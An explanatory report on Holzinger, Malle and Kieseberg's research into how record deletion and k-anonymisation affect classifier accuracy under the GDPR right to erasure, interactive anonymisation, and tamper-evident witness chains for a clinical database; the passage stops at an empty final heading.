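# Andreas Holzinger, Bernd Malle and Peter Kieseberg on privacy-aware machine learning and the right to be forgotten

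## Who did this work, and what problem did it address?

The right to be forgotten, which European law also calls the right to erasure, lets people have an organisation delete the personal data it holds about them, on certain grounds and with exceptions. In machine learning, programs work out rules from stored examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. When those examples are records about people, such as patients or customers, the program has less to learn from if they withdraw their records. Between 2015 and 2017, Andreas Holzinger's research group in Graz and security researchers at SBA Research in Vienna tried to find out how much this matters. They deleted and blurred records in a census dataset and measured the effect on the results, let people steer the blurring, and designed a database that would reveal later tampering.

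### The people and the papers

In 2016 Holzinger headed the HCI-KDD (human-computer interaction and knowledge discovery/data mining) research unit at the Medical University of Graz. He was also an associate professor of applied computer science at Graz University of Technology. His first doctorate was in cognitive science. Bernd Malle had just finished a master's degree in software development under him, with a thesis on an online tool for exploring graphs (networks of linked points). Edgar Weippl had co-founded SBA Research, where he was research director, and he taught at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. These details come from the biographies printed with *A tamper-proof audit and control system for the doctor in the loop*, which Kieseberg, Malle and colleagues published in March 2016.

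Peter Kieseberg, a mathematician who had specialised in cryptography, worked in both cities. He had coordinated research at SBA since 2010, according to the staff page *Peter Kieseberg* at FH St. Pölten, the university of applied sciences where he has taught since November 2017. From 2014 he was also a visiting doctoral researcher in Holzinger's group.

Their papers, in order:

- August 2015: *Witnesses for the Doctor in the Loop*, by Kieseberg, Johannes Schantl, Peter Frühwirt, Weippl and Holzinger, on protecting the records of a doctor who supplies data to a learning system and gets treatment advice back.
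- January 2016: *Trust for the "Doctor in the Loop"*, a short article by Kieseberg, Weippl and Holzinger on trust and legal responsibility in such a set-up.
- March 2016: the tamper-proof audit paper, by Kieseberg, Malle, Frühwirt, Weippl and Holzinger, an extended version of *Witnesses*.
- August 2016: *The Right to Be Forgotten*, by Malle, Kieseberg, Weippl and Holzinger, the first of the deletion and anonymisation experiments.
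- October 2016: *Privacy Aware Machine Learning and the Right to be Forgotten*, by Malle, Kieseberg and colleagues, an article for the magazine *ERCIM News*. The other authors were Sebastian Schrittwieser, of St. Pölten, and Holzinger.
- August 2017: *DO NOT DISTURB?*, by Malle, Kieseberg and Holzinger, which extends the experiments.
- September 2017: *Interactive Anonymization for Privacy aware Machine Learning*, by the same three, on letting people guide the anonymisation.

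Holzinger and Kieseberg co-wrote all seven papers. Kieseberg is first author of the papers on the doctor's database, and Malle is first author of those on deletion and anonymisation. Weippl did not co-write the last three.

### Google Spain and Article 17

In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection agency that a Google search on his name brought up two pages of the newspaper *La Vanguardia* about a past auction of his repossessed home. Google replied that it was only a processor of the data, not a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data and so has heavier legal duties. A Spanish court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled against Google on 13 May 2014. It held that a search engine operator is responsible for the personal data it processes from other people's web pages. A person can therefore ask the operator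 directly to remove a link, and can go to the authorities if it refuses.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the judgment, a person's privacy normally outweighs both the operator's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching the person's name, but it might not if the person plays a role in public life.

A ruling on search links has no obvious bearing on the data behind a medical classifier. In October 2016 Malle and colleagues observed that the public debate was still mostly about search indexes, and argued that the technical difficulty lay deeper, in what happens to a learning algorithm when someone removes information from the data it depends on. By then the EU had a general rule on erasure. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, entered into force on 24 May 2016 and has applied since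 25 May 2018. (The group was a little careless with the dates: the October 2016 article still calls the regulation a draft, and the 2017 papers have it taking effect on 1 June 2018.)

Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, entitles a person to have a controller erase their data. Kieseberg later went through the provision with two legal scholars. As Fosch Villaronga, Kieseberg and Li (2018), in *Humans Forget, Machines Remember*, set out the grounds, the controller must erase the data without undue delay if any one of these applies:

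- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground for processing;
- the person objects to the processing and the controller has no overriding legitimate reason to continue, or the person objects to direct marketing;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase them;
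- the controller collected the data when offering online services to a child.

Malle and colleagues summarize all this as a duty to remove a customer's data "upon request". That is broader than Article 17, which requires erasure only when one of these grounds applies, and makes exceptions even then.

### The worry about competition

Malle and colleagues were concerned partly with the commercial effects of erasure. In the October 2016 article, they reasoned that many learning systems draw on a large store of past data, which they call a knowledge base, and that deleting from it tends to make the results worse. They argued that this puts organisations subject to a right-to-be-forgotten law at "a serious disadvantage" against those that are not. Their example is software that helps clinicians make decisions. A company outside the law's reach can train its algorithms on a fuller dataset and so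 sell a better product anywhere in the world. They granted that real effects might be milder than those in their experiments, but thought that even a few percentage points could matter in a crucial application or a crowded market. The abstract of *DO NOT DISTURB?* repeats the concern, specifically about European companies.

The group offered no market data to support this argument. It holds only if enough people request deletion, or those who do are unusual enough as a group, to change a classifier's score, and if the foreign competitor has comparable records that the GDPR does not cover. The group set out to measure how much missing records change a score and did not examine what data competitors have.

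They saw two options for organisations. The first was to keep learning from the original data and accept the duty to delete. That meant connecting even backup and statistical systems to the deletion process, so that a forgotten record would not reappear. Malle and colleagues pointed out in August 2016 that knowledge bases often keep fragments of a record with no link back to the person, so an organisation might also have to rebuild its knowledge base after every deletion request. The second option was to anonymise everything in advance. On their reading of the law, the right to be forgotten would then no longer apply, but the organisation would be learning from coarser data. In *Interactive Anonymization*, Malle and colleagues called the resulting loss of usefulness "a serious impediment to research operations". Most of the group's experiments address which option has the greater drawbacks.

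### Four technical options

In October 2016, Malle and colleagues considered four ways to analyse sensitive data, including anonymisation. They judged all four impractical at the time, because of either their cost or their effect on the results.

A trusted environment is a closed, well-guarded computing system in which the analysis runs on the real data. The authors called this the most popular strategy but objected that it was expensive. The organisation must reserve the machines even if it rarely runs the analysis, it cannot use shared cloud computers, and it needs audits, fully trusted operators and controls against insiders.

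To anonymise data, the organisation replaces exact values with vaguer ones until a minimum number of records look the same. The objection to this method was that it damages the results, and the group had measured that damage for classifiers.

Pseudonymisation replaces a sensitive value with a placeholder and uses the same placeholder wherever that value recurs, which preserves the dataset's internal structure. The authors raised no objection specific to it, but a constant placeholder keeps all of a person's records linked, and enough linked records can identify the person.

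The last option was to calculate on encrypted values. Write F for encryption and F⁻¹ for decryption. The authors wanted a scheme in which

$$x + y = F^{-1}(F(x) + F(y)).$$

A hospital could encrypt the numbers 3 and 4 and send them to an outside computer, which would add the encrypted values without being able to read them. The hospital would then decrypt the answer and get 7. The authors considered the available algorithms far too slow for almost any real use. They called the technique "functional encryption", but it is usually called homomorphic encryption. Functional encryption normally means a scheme in which the holder of a special key learns only the value of one chosen function of the encrypted data.

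### k-anonymity

For their experiments the group used a form of anonymisation called k-anonymity, which starts by sorting a table's columns into three kinds. Identifiers, such as a name, an email address or a social security number, identify a person directly, and the data holder usually removes them. Sensitive data, such as a diagnosis or an income, are what the researcher wants to study, and they stay unchanged. Quasi-identifiers, such as an age or a postcode, don't identify anyone on their own, but several together may fit only one person. Malle and colleagues cite a finding from 2002 that postcode, gender and date of birth were enough to make 87% of Americans identifiable. Deleting these columns would protect privacy but lose useful information, such as the postcodes needed to study how a disease spreads.

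A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k−1 others. The data holder achieves this mainly by generalisation, replacing values with coarser ones from a prepared hierarchy. The postcodes 8010 and 8045 both become 80\*\*. If a record with 8500 must be grouped with them, all three become 8\*\*\*. The top of the hierarchy is a single asterisk, which stands for any postcode. In the invented example below, k is 3.

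| Name (removed) | Age before | Age after | Postcode before | Postcode after | Diagnosis (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 31 | 30–39 | 8010 | 80\*\* | asthma |
| Boris | 34 | 30–39 | 8045 | 80\*\* | diabetes |
| Clara | 38 | 30–39 | 8020 | 80\*\* | asthma |
| David | 52 | 50–59 | 8501 | 85\*\* | migraine |
| Eva | 55 | 50–59 | 8530 | 85\*\* | migraine |
| Felix | 59 | 50–59 | 8570 | 85\*\* | migraine |

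Someone who knows that Boris is 34 and lives in 8045 can narrow him down only to three rows. Grouping six records is easy, but a real table can be grouped in an enormous number of ways. Finding the grouping that loses the least detail is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Extra columns make this harder, because records with more attributes have fewer close matches, so more detail has to be removed to make the records in a group match.

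The table also shows a weakness of k-anonymity. Anyone who knows Eva's age and postcode, and that she is in the data, learns that she has migraine, because everyone in her group does. A refinement called l-diversity prevents this by requiring at least l different sensitive values in every group. Another, t-closeness, requires the distribution of sensitive values within each group to differ from the distribution in the whole table by no more than a threshold t. Differential privacy instead adds controlled random noise to the answers a database returns, so that one person's presence or absence hardly changes them. In *Interactive Anonymization*, Malle and colleagues described k-anonymity as the industry standard and tested none of the other conditions, so their measurements don't include any further loss the stricter ones would have caused.

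### Measuring the damage

The group's yardstick was the F1 score of a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories. It combines two simpler figures. Precision is the share of the records the classifier flags that really belong to the category. Recall is the share of the records in the category that the classifier manages to flag. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

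$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people earn more than $50,000 a year, and a classifier flags 160 people as high earners, 120 of them correctly. Its precision is 120/160, or 0.75, its recall is 120/200, or 0.60, and its F1 score is about 0.67. Accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a program that never flagged anyone would classify 800 of the 1,000 people correctly but have an F1 score of zero.

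Suppose the same classifier, trained on poorer data, still flags 160 people but is right about only 114. It misses six more high earners and wrongly flags six more people, so its F1 score drops to 0.63. This drop is roughly the "few percentage points" that the authors thought could decide a competitive market.

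## What harms a classifier more, deleting some records or anonymising them all?

In August 2016 Malle and colleagues concluded that deleting some records harmed classifiers less than anonymising them all. From one table of census records, they made 30 versions with some records missing and 15 with every record anonymised, then measured how well four classifiers did on each. Later studies suggest that much of the damage from anonymisation depends on how the records are anonymised.

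### The data and the 45 altered versions

The table was the "adult" dataset, a standard set of records from the 1994 US census. It lists each person's age, education, marital status, occupation and so on, and the classifier has to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The group removed the incomplete records, which left 30,162 of roughly 32,000. They also dropped one column that duplicated another and turned the rest into yes-or-no attributes. "Native country", for example, became a separate yes-or-no attribute for each country.

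They chose four common classifiers. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the records. Gradient boosting also combines trees, but adds them one at a time, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Logistic regression gives each attribute value a positive or negative weight and converts the total into a probability. A linear support vector classifier (linear SVC) finds the flat boundary that best separates the two classes.

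For the deletion tests, the group picked the three attribute values that most strongly indicated a high income, such as a capital gain above $2,000, and the three that most strongly indicated a low one. For each value, they deleted 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the records containing it, which gave 30 datasets in total.

For the anonymisation tests, the group set k to 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, and tried each value with three weight vectors, which set how much each attribute's detail matters. One vector treated all attributes equally. Another gave age a weight of 0.88 and everything else 0.01, and the last did the same for race. Those weights add up to one only if there are 13 attributes, the number in the dataset without income and the duplicate column. So the group apparently anonymised every column the classifiers could learn from, including some, like capital gains, that an outsider trying to identify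 someone would rarely know.

### How SaNGreeA groups the records

The anonymisation algorithm was SaNGreeA, short for "social network greedy clustering", which Alina Campan and Traian Marius Truta published in 2008. "Greedy" means that it takes the cheapest next step and never goes back to reconsider. It works like this:

1. Pick a record at random to start a group.
2. For every record that has no group yet, calculate how much detail the group would lose if that record joined.
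3. Add the record that costs the least, and coarsen the group's values until they cover it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the group has k records, then start another group from a new random record.
5. If fewer than k records are left over at the end, distribute them among the existing groups.

Doubling the number of records roughly quadruples the work, and processing the full dataset took up to an hour. Campan and Truta had designed the algorithm for social networks, with a second measure of the information lost about who is connected to whom. Malle and colleagues left out that measure because they had no suitable real network and did not trust results from an artificial one.

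The cost in step 2 is the generalisation information loss (GIL). For a group c with s numerical attributes and t categorical ones, it is

$$\text{GIL}(c) = |c| \left( \sum_{j=1}^{s} \frac{\text{range of attribute } j \text{ in the group}}{\text{range of attribute } j \text{ in the table}} + \sum_{j=1}^{t} \frac{\text{levels generalised}}{\text{levels in the hierarchy}} \right)$$

where |c| is the number of records in the group. Suppose three people are aged between 35 and 40, in a table whose ages run from 17 to 90. They come from France, Germany and Belgium, which all become "Western Europe", one step up a hierarchy that has two. The loss is

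$$3 \times \left( \frac{5}{73} + \frac{1}{2} \right) \approx 1.71.$$

Dividing the loss by the number of records times the number of attributes, here 3 × 2, gives a normalised loss of 0.28. The scale runs from 0, where every value is exact, to 1, where every value is completely blurred.

The weights can change which people are grouped together. Suppose a group contains a 35-year-old from France and a 40-year-old from Germany, and the only candidates for the third member are a 38-year-old from Japan and a 60-year-old from France. With equal weights, adding the 38-year-old gives an information loss of 3.21, because the country becomes "any", and adding the 60-year-old gives 2.53, so the 60-year-old joins. If age has a weight of 0.88 and country 0.01, the losses become 0.21 and 0.92, and the 38-year-old joins instead.

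### What happened to the scores

Every classifier's F1 score dropped steeply as soon as the group anonymised the data, then declined more gradually as k rose. The random forest was the most sensitive to slight anonymisation but degraded less at higher values of k. Linear SVC and logistic regression performed worst, though they had also started from lower scores.

Malle and colleagues suspected that anonymisation harmed the classifiers by making the data more lopsided as well as by removing detail. In the original table, "United States" was far more common than any other native country. At k = 19 it no longer dominated, but in several columns the asterisk that stands for "any value" had become so common that the data were even more lopsided than before.

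Deletion affected scores differently from anonymisation. When the group removed records with large capital gains, scores fell roughly in a straight line. When it removed records with the other two high-income markers, scores changed little at first and fell sharply only at high rates of deletion. The group took this to mean that a classifier can work with few examples of a very informative value.

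Deleting the records with low-income markers left the scores about the same or raised them slightly. The group had expected another decline. They could not explain the result and listed it as an open problem.

They concluded that complying with deletion requests was better than anonymising a database in advance. They also called their results "highly selective" and wanted them repeated with more algorithms on larger and more varied datasets.

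### The 2017 extension

A year later Malle, Kieseberg and Holzinger used the same 30,162 records to test classifiers on harder tasks than choosing between two income brackets. The classifiers had to predict a person's marital status, which has seven possible values, or level of education, sorted into four groups. The researchers also raised k as high as 100.

For marital status, deleting the most informative values sharply lowered the scores, while deleting the least informative ones raised them. For education the curves were erratic, because a value that helps to recognise one level of schooling may not help with another. Anonymisation mostly produced the same pattern as before, but when the weights favoured age or race, the random forest's score fell sharply at low k and then recovered as k rose to 100. The authors admitted that they could not adequately explain this.

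They then asked what would happen if the people requesting deletion were unusual. This seems plausible on a social network, for example, where people who behave abnormally may have more reason to want to be forgotten. They used an isolation forest, an algorithm that finds records that are easy to separate from the rest, to remove the most unusual records first. Removing up to 5% of the table hardly affected the income predictions, so they continued until they had removed 95%, leaving about 1,500 records. For comparison, they also deleted the same shares at random.

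Scores fell only slightly until about 55% of the records had been deleted, then dropped sharply. Under random deletion, scores did not change significantly over the whole range.

Their last experiment combined the two treatments. A group containing an outlier has to be given very coarse values, so they removed the most unusual 30% of records before anonymising the rest, and tested the classifiers on marital status. This mostly worked better than anonymisation alone, although logistic regression did worse with the age and race weights. At k = 3, the random forest scored only 2% below its result on the original data, and gradient boosting with equal weights came within half a percentage point. The authors were astonished by the good results, but wondered whether they would hold for real-world data or a more sophisticated anonymisation algorithm.

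### Does the comparison support the conclusion?

The 2017 paper again advised preferring deletion to anonymisation. The objections below are based on the design of the experiments, and the group did not raise them itself.

Deletion removes the records of people who asked to leave but keeps everyone else's exact record in the table. Anonymising at k = 3 gives all 30,162 people some protection. A smaller drop in F1 after deletion therefore doesn't mean that deletion provides the same privacy with less harm to the classifier.

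The group also didn't change the same number of records in the two treatments. If one person in ten has a certain attribute value, deleting a fifth of those records affects 2% of the table, whereas anonymisation can alter every row. However, the group deliberately deleted informative records, which people making ordinary requests would not do. This made the test harder on deletion, so the mild losses at low deletion rates are more convincing.

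A more awkward problem is that neither paper says whether the group also deleted test records, the ones set aside to check a classifier's predictions. If it did, F1 could change even if the classifier stayed the same. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) puts the share of people earning more than $50,000 at 23.9% in its sample of the adult data. The invented example below starts with 1,000 test records, 240 of them high earners, and uses the same classifier throughout.

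| Test records | High earners found | Low earners flagged by mistake | High earners missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 144 | 36 | 96 | 0.69 |
| After removing 300 with a low-income marker | 144 | 32 | 80 | 0.72 |
| After removing 60 with a high-income marker | 84 | 36 | 96 | 0.56 |

Most of the 300 people in the second case are low earners whom the classifier had correctly labelled, and F1 for high earners doesn't count them. The few high earners among them look like low earners, so the classifier had missed them, and removing them raises the score. In the third case the score falls sharply because the people easiest to recognise as high earners have been removed. This could explain the group's surprise, and would also mean that they overstated the harm from deleting high-income markers.

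Something similar could happen if they filtered only the training data. With fewer low earners to learn from, a classifier becomes more likely to predict a high income. It then finds more of the high earners but also mistakes more low earners for high earners, and F1 can rise.

The combined experiment raises the same doubt. Removing 30% of the table leaves out about 9,000 people. If the test also left them out, the near-perfect score does not show how the classifier would perform on them.

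The results for random deletion weaken the group's worry about competition. If a classifier does about as well with 1,500 records as with 30,000, a European company that loses a few per cent of its customers' data has little to fear from a foreign rival. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, likewise found only minor losses when they cut the adult data to random samples as small as 10%. Even when the most unusual people's records were deleted first, more than half the table had to go before the scores fell sharply. The worry still makes sense where requests are far from random and data are scarce, for instance if all the data on a rare disease come from a handful of patients. The adult dataset can't show how often that happens.

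### Later tests with other methods

Kieseberg returned to the subject with Slijepčević, Henzl and other colleagues at St. Pölten. In *k-Anonymity in practice* (2021), they described the 2017 study as a preliminary analysis and ran a broader one with four anonymisation algorithms, four classifiers, four datasets and every k from 2 to 100. They did not repeat the deletion experiments.

The algorithm that came out best was Mondrian. It works in the opposite direction to SaNGreeA, starting with all the records in one group and splitting it again and again, usually at the median of the attribute with the widest range, until no further split would leave at least k records on each side. The team summarised the losses for values of k up to 100 as follows:

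| Dataset | Records | What the classifier predicts | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above or below $50,000 | Almost none (random forest with Mondrian) |
| Contraceptive choice | 1,473 | Method of contraception | 7% (linear support vector machine) |
| California housing | 20,640 | Location relative to the ocean | 13% |
| Mammography | 830 | Benign or malignant tissue | 13% |

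Some of the detailed results are worse than these figures. On the mammography data, F1 fell by 18 to 58% from k = 59 onwards under Mondrian and one other algorithm. With 830 records and groups that large, a classifier soon had only two or three distinct groups to tell apart.

Different set-ups may explain why the result for the adult data seems to contradict the 2016 finding. Slijepčević and colleagues blurred eight attributes and removed all the others, even from the original data they used as the benchmark. Their classifiers therefore never had data on capital gains, so anonymisation could not take it away. Arcolezi and colleagues treated every attribute as a quasi-identifier, as the Graz group apparently had, and found that accuracy and F1 on the adult data fell consistently as k rose to 100.

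Slijepčević and colleagues also came across a possible cause of the steep first drop. In early trials, they gave the classifiers age ranges such as "1–5" as text labels, which the classifiers treated as many separate, unordered categories. Scores were poor at small k and improved as k grew and the ranges merged. Replacing each range with its average fixed this. Malle and colleagues had also turned attributes into yes-or-no categories, but did not say how they handled ranges. If they used labels, that might explain both the sudden loss at k = 3 and the random forest's puzzling recovery in 2017, though only rerunning their code could confirm this.

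The same study gives a reason to distrust GIL as a guide. One algorithm, Optimal Lattice Anonymization, chooses a single level of detail for each whole column. On the adult data, its biggest drop in F1 came at k = 85, when it removed all detail from marital status, one of the best predictors of income. With equal weights, a measure like GIL treats the loss of a useful column the same as the loss of a useless one, and the team found that doubling the measured information loss need not affect a classifier much. *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss*, an analysis of 719,387 hospital stays in Mannheim, addresses a related problem, which is that anonymisation tools report their own loss figures but don't warn users about distortions in later analyses.

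One remedy is to let the prediction task guide the anonymisation. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) compares such a target-driven method with one that splits the records blindly, at 11 values of k from 2 to 30. On the adult data the target-driven method had the higher F1 score every time, by 0.157 on average. At k = 25 it scored 0.61 and the blind method 0.24. Two tables can thus meet the same privacy condition and differ enormously in usefulness, so a result from SaNGreeA alone can't settle what anonymisation costs. (The catch is that data tailored to one prediction may serve badly for another.)

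F1 also greatly understates some of the harm. Arcolezi and colleagues measured how often a classifier correctly identified high earners among men and among women. The two rates differed by 0.2 on the original Adult dataset and by nearly 0.8 at k = 100.

Other recent work combines deletion and anonymisation. Lange, Vidanage and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data*, studied tables in which each person decides what to reveal, so one row may give an exact age, another a range and a third nothing. They found that a blurred value was better for the classifier than a missing one, provided that the software used the meaning of the range and treated training and test data consistently. People who might otherwise demand deletion could therefore agree to give less precise data instead. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2025), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy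 Guarantees*, train a model on anonymised data and then refine it on the originals. When somebody asks to be forgotten, they return to the model trained on anonymised data and refine it again without that person's record.

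## What part did the human in the loop play?

In the experiments on deletion and anonymisation, the researchers chose how much weight to give each attribute's detail. In September 2017 Malle and colleagues let other people choose the weights and tested whether this made the anonymised data more useful to a classifier. The group had already written about a person with a much larger role, a doctor who treats patients on the advice of a learning system, and had designed a database to protect that doctor from tampered records.

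### Why ask a person?

The details worth keeping depend on what the data are for. Malle and colleagues imagined a doctor who has to release a dataset. If the recipients want to study how a disease spreads, postcodes probably matter much more than occupation or race. For a study of skin cancer, race might be essential and the postcode negligible. An algorithm that only minimises information loss doesn't take the purpose of the study into account.

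Earlier tools gave people a smaller part. One let the user pick k and then reported the information loss. Another, the Cornell Anonymization Toolkit, finished a run before asking whether the user was satisfied. A third method let people set limits on generalisation beforehand. The Graz group wanted interactive machine learning, in which a person's decisions change the algorithm's parameters while it runs. Their more general argument was that finding the best grouping of records is NP-hard, and that people are far better than machines at approximating solutions to such problems and at learning from a few examples.

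### Sliders and sorting

The data were again the adult census records, and the classifiers had to predict income, marital status or level of education. The researchers compared three ways of setting the weights:

- **Equal weights.** Every attribute counted the same, and nobody had to choose anything.
- **Sliders.** Participants moved sliders to show which attributes they thought important for a particular prediction. The authors call this condition "bias".
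- **Sorting.** Participants saw a record and two partly anonymised groups, and moved the record into one of them. From a series of these choices, the program worked out which attributes they wanted to preserve.

Only the sorting task was interactive by the authors' definition. In an invented example, the aim is to predict marital status, and a participant must place a 45-year-old husband's record in one of two groups. One group contains husbands of all ages, and the other people in their forties with various family roles. A participant who puts him with the husbands indicates that the "relationship" column matters more than age, and the algorithm adjusts its weights.

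Participants worked on 500 records in a web browser. The researchers had removed capital gains and losses, which they considered too skewed to be useful to people, although a large capital gain had been one of the strongest signs of a high income in the 2016 experiments. They then applied the resulting weights to a larger sample, using SaNGreeA, the same greedy algorithm as before. With 129 weight vectors and six values of k (5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200), they produced 774 anonymised datasets. They ran the same four classifiers on all of them and averaged the F1 scores for each way of setting the weights. (They give the size of the larger sample as 3,000 records in one place and 5,000 in another, and do not report how many people took part.)

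### What the participants' weights achieved

| Prediction | Which weights did best | The authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Sliders, consistently | Participants gave a high weight to "relationship", which correlates strongly with marital status |
| Education | Mostly sliders, with equal weights slightly ahead at very high k | Seemingly useful clues, such as income or working hours, may mislead people |
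| Income | Usually equal weights; sorting generally beat sliders | Stereotypes about gender, race or marriage may have misled people using the sliders |

In the abstract, the authors write that "human knowledge can yield measurably better classification results than a rigid automatic approach". This is true of the sliders on marital status and, for most values of k, on education, but not of the sorting task, which was the new idea. In their discussion, they acknowledge that live interaction did not significantly outperform equal weights or, especially, the sliders.

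Even the sliders' clear win is modest. The relationship column contains values such as "husband" and "wife", so anyone predicting marital status will want to keep it. A program could discover this by measuring how well each column predicts the target. The explanation for the income result is also doubtful, at least for marriage. The later St. Pölten study found that marital status was one of the best predictors of income in this dataset, so a participant who relied on that stereotype should have done well.

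Malle and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the disappointing result of the sorting task. The first was that SaNGreeA is slow, so they could use only 500 records if the program was to respond in real time. With so few records, the values in each group soon became "any", and once nearly all the values in both groups on the screen had done so, it hardly mattered where a participant put the next record. The second was that participants weren't really trying. The researchers wanted to repeat the experiment with a faster algorithm, and expected medical professionals working on cancer data to do significantly better than preset weights.

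The design raises further doubts that they did not discuss. There is only one way to weight everything equally, so that condition had a single dataset at each k, while the scores for the participants' weights were averages over many. If SaNGreeA started from randomly chosen records, another run with equal weights could have changed the ranking wherever the scores were close. Averaging also hides whether a few participants chose excellent weights, which a hospital with one good expert would want to know. At k = 200, a sample of 3,000 records can form at most 15 groups. The authors were surprised that scores held up at this level, but with so few distinct groups, small differences between the conditions mean little.

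The experiment also did little to test their argument about human intuition. Participants supplied the weights, but the SaNGreeA algorithm still grouped the records in the 774 datasets.

### The doctor in the loop

A participant who sorted records badly made the classifier somewhat less accurate, but a doctor who acts on bad data can harm a patient. In August 2015 Kieseberg and colleagues described a system in which a doctor enters data about patients, including how they react to treatment, and corrects results that look wrong. Learning algorithms combine these data with outside medical research and send back treatment advice. All of this information passes through a central database called the knowledge base.

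The doctor has to trust results based on data that other people and programs have stored, yet remains primarily responsible for the treatment. A doctor who helps to select the source data may become responsible for even more while losing control over the process. If a treatment goes wrong, both the doctor and whoever runs the algorithms have a motive to alter the record. A doctor who entered a wrong value could secretly correct it to make the system appear at fault, and whoever runs the algorithms could change the advice to make it look as if the doctor ignored it. In March 2016 Kieseberg and colleagues added outside attackers, such as criminals who want to obtain drugs illegally or terrorists who want to destroy trust in a national health system.

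Doctors also have to be willing to use such a system. In a January 2016 article, Kieseberg, Weippl and Holzinger observed that many doctors are practitioners, not researchers, and argued that the literature had discussed privacy and security at length but neglected trust. They also asked who is responsible for a result that combines a doctor's knowledge with machine learning. There were no guidelines, and the law differed even between EU countries. The three hoped that a planned working group of the Research Data Alliance, an international body that promotes data sharing, would define procedures that doctors could follow without fear of prosecution.

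### Chained witnesses

The group's technical solution came from database forensics, the search for evidence inside databases. A database keeps an internal transaction log so that it can return to a consistent state after a crash. In 2014 Frühwirt, Kieseberg and colleagues, in *Towards a Forensic-Aware Database Solution*, proposed attaching a short code, called a witness, to every entry in this log. The witness for entry number i is

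$$w_i = H(w_{i-1} \,\|\, D_i \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, r_i)$$

where

- $D_i$ is the data written to the database;
- $t_i$ is the time of writing;
- $w_{i-1}$ is the witness of the previous entry;
- $r_i$ is a secret number, which a random number generator calculates from the previous one, $r_{i-1}$;
- $\|$ means that the items are joined into one string;
- $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a string of any length into a code of fixed length. Changing one character of the string produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the string.

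A trusted third party starts the chain by picking a secret seed s. The generator produces r₀ from s, and the first witness is w₀ = H(r₀).

Suppose a system recommends 10 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and a doctor enters a patient's weight as 80 kg when it is really 50 kg. The log then contains these entries:

| Entry | Time | Data | Witness | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Doctor: weight 80 kg | w₁ | w₀, entry 1, 09:00, r₁ |
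| 2 | 09:01 | System: give 800 mg | w₂ | w₁, entry 2, 09:01, r₂ |
| 3 | 09:10 | Doctor: 800 mg given | w₃ | w₂, entry 3, 09:10, r₃ |

The patient falls ill, and the doctor persuades a database administrator to change 80 to 50 in the log, so that the system seems to have miscalculated the dose. The first entry no longer matches w₁. To hide the change they need a new w₁, which they can't calculate without r₁. They also need a new w₂, because it depends on w₁, and then a new w₃. Only the secret numbers prevent the administrator from recalculating the whole chain, since the hash function is public and everything else is in the log. The database fetches each secret number and uses it immediately, in a step that the administrator can't see or interrupt.

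The doctor can still correct the mistake openly. The database then logs the correction as a new entry with its own time and witness, and leaves the original entry in place.

To check the records, the trusted third party replays the log from a backup it has already verified, regenerating the secret numbers from s and recalculating each witness. The first witness that doesn't match shows where somebody altered the log. The third party then compares the replayed database with the live one, bit by bit, to find changes made directly in the files. A person with access to those files could still insert a false prescription and remove it before the next check, so the authors recommended frequent checks at random times.

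### The 2016 additions

The first version of the medical design had only one doctor. In March 2016 Kieseberg and colleagues extended it to several by including the user's identity, M, in the string:

$$w_i = H(w_{i-1} \,\|\, D_i \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, M_i \,\|\, r_i)$$

Doctors can then no longer disguise their changes as a colleague's, even if several of them conspire. This works only if everyone has a separate account. The witness identifies only the account, so it would not expose someone who used a colleague's unlocked computer.

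They also adapted the method to closed-source databases, such as those from Oracle and IBM, whose code a hospital can't modify. These products can replicate data by sending a continuous stream of changes to standby copies. An extra machine cuts this stream into blocks of fixed length and adds a witness to each block before it reaches the copy. Even an attacker with full control of the original server can't alter what has already arrived.

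The third party has to do much more in this version. In the original design it stores a seed and does occasional checks, but here it has to run a complete database that can take in data as fast as the hospital's own. Commercial products also require licences and trained staff. The authors thought these requirements would make it hard for one central body to serve many operators.

### What the log can prove

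A chain of witnesses reveals later changes but not false entries. In the example, it preserves the wrong weight just as it would the right one. The authors assumed that doctors enter data honestly and that the data are correct at that moment. They also assumed that doctors receive all results through the database, so advice given by telephone would not be recorded.

Another assumption was that the parties are independent, but the authors recognised that one hospital might control the doctor, the database, some of the algorithms and even the supposedly trusted third party. They recommended using an outside organisation and strictly separating people's duties.

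Frühwirt and colleagues did not claim to stop an attacker with full control of the server, who could read the secret numbers from memory or replace the hash function with a weaker one. They said entries from before the break-in would remain safe, because nobody can calculate the generator's earlier numbers from its later ones.

Even a flawless log would not settle who is legally responsible. If the system had recommended the wrong dose for a correctly entered weight, the log could prove it, but a court might still decide that the doctor should have noticed the error.

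The evidence that the method is practical concerns only the database. Frühwirt and colleagues built a prototype in MySQL, an open-source database, and found that it handled about 0.3% fewer transactions on average. Each entry needed an extra 280 bits of storage. Both the 2015 and the March 2016 papers left a prototype of the medical system to future work, so they contain no evidence of how well doctors could use it. Tamper-evident logs still feature in proposals for clinical AI. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* describes a system that answers a clinician's question with references while a background module logs every step. The argument is that investigators can then trace an error to a particular input.

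### Erasing a patient from the log

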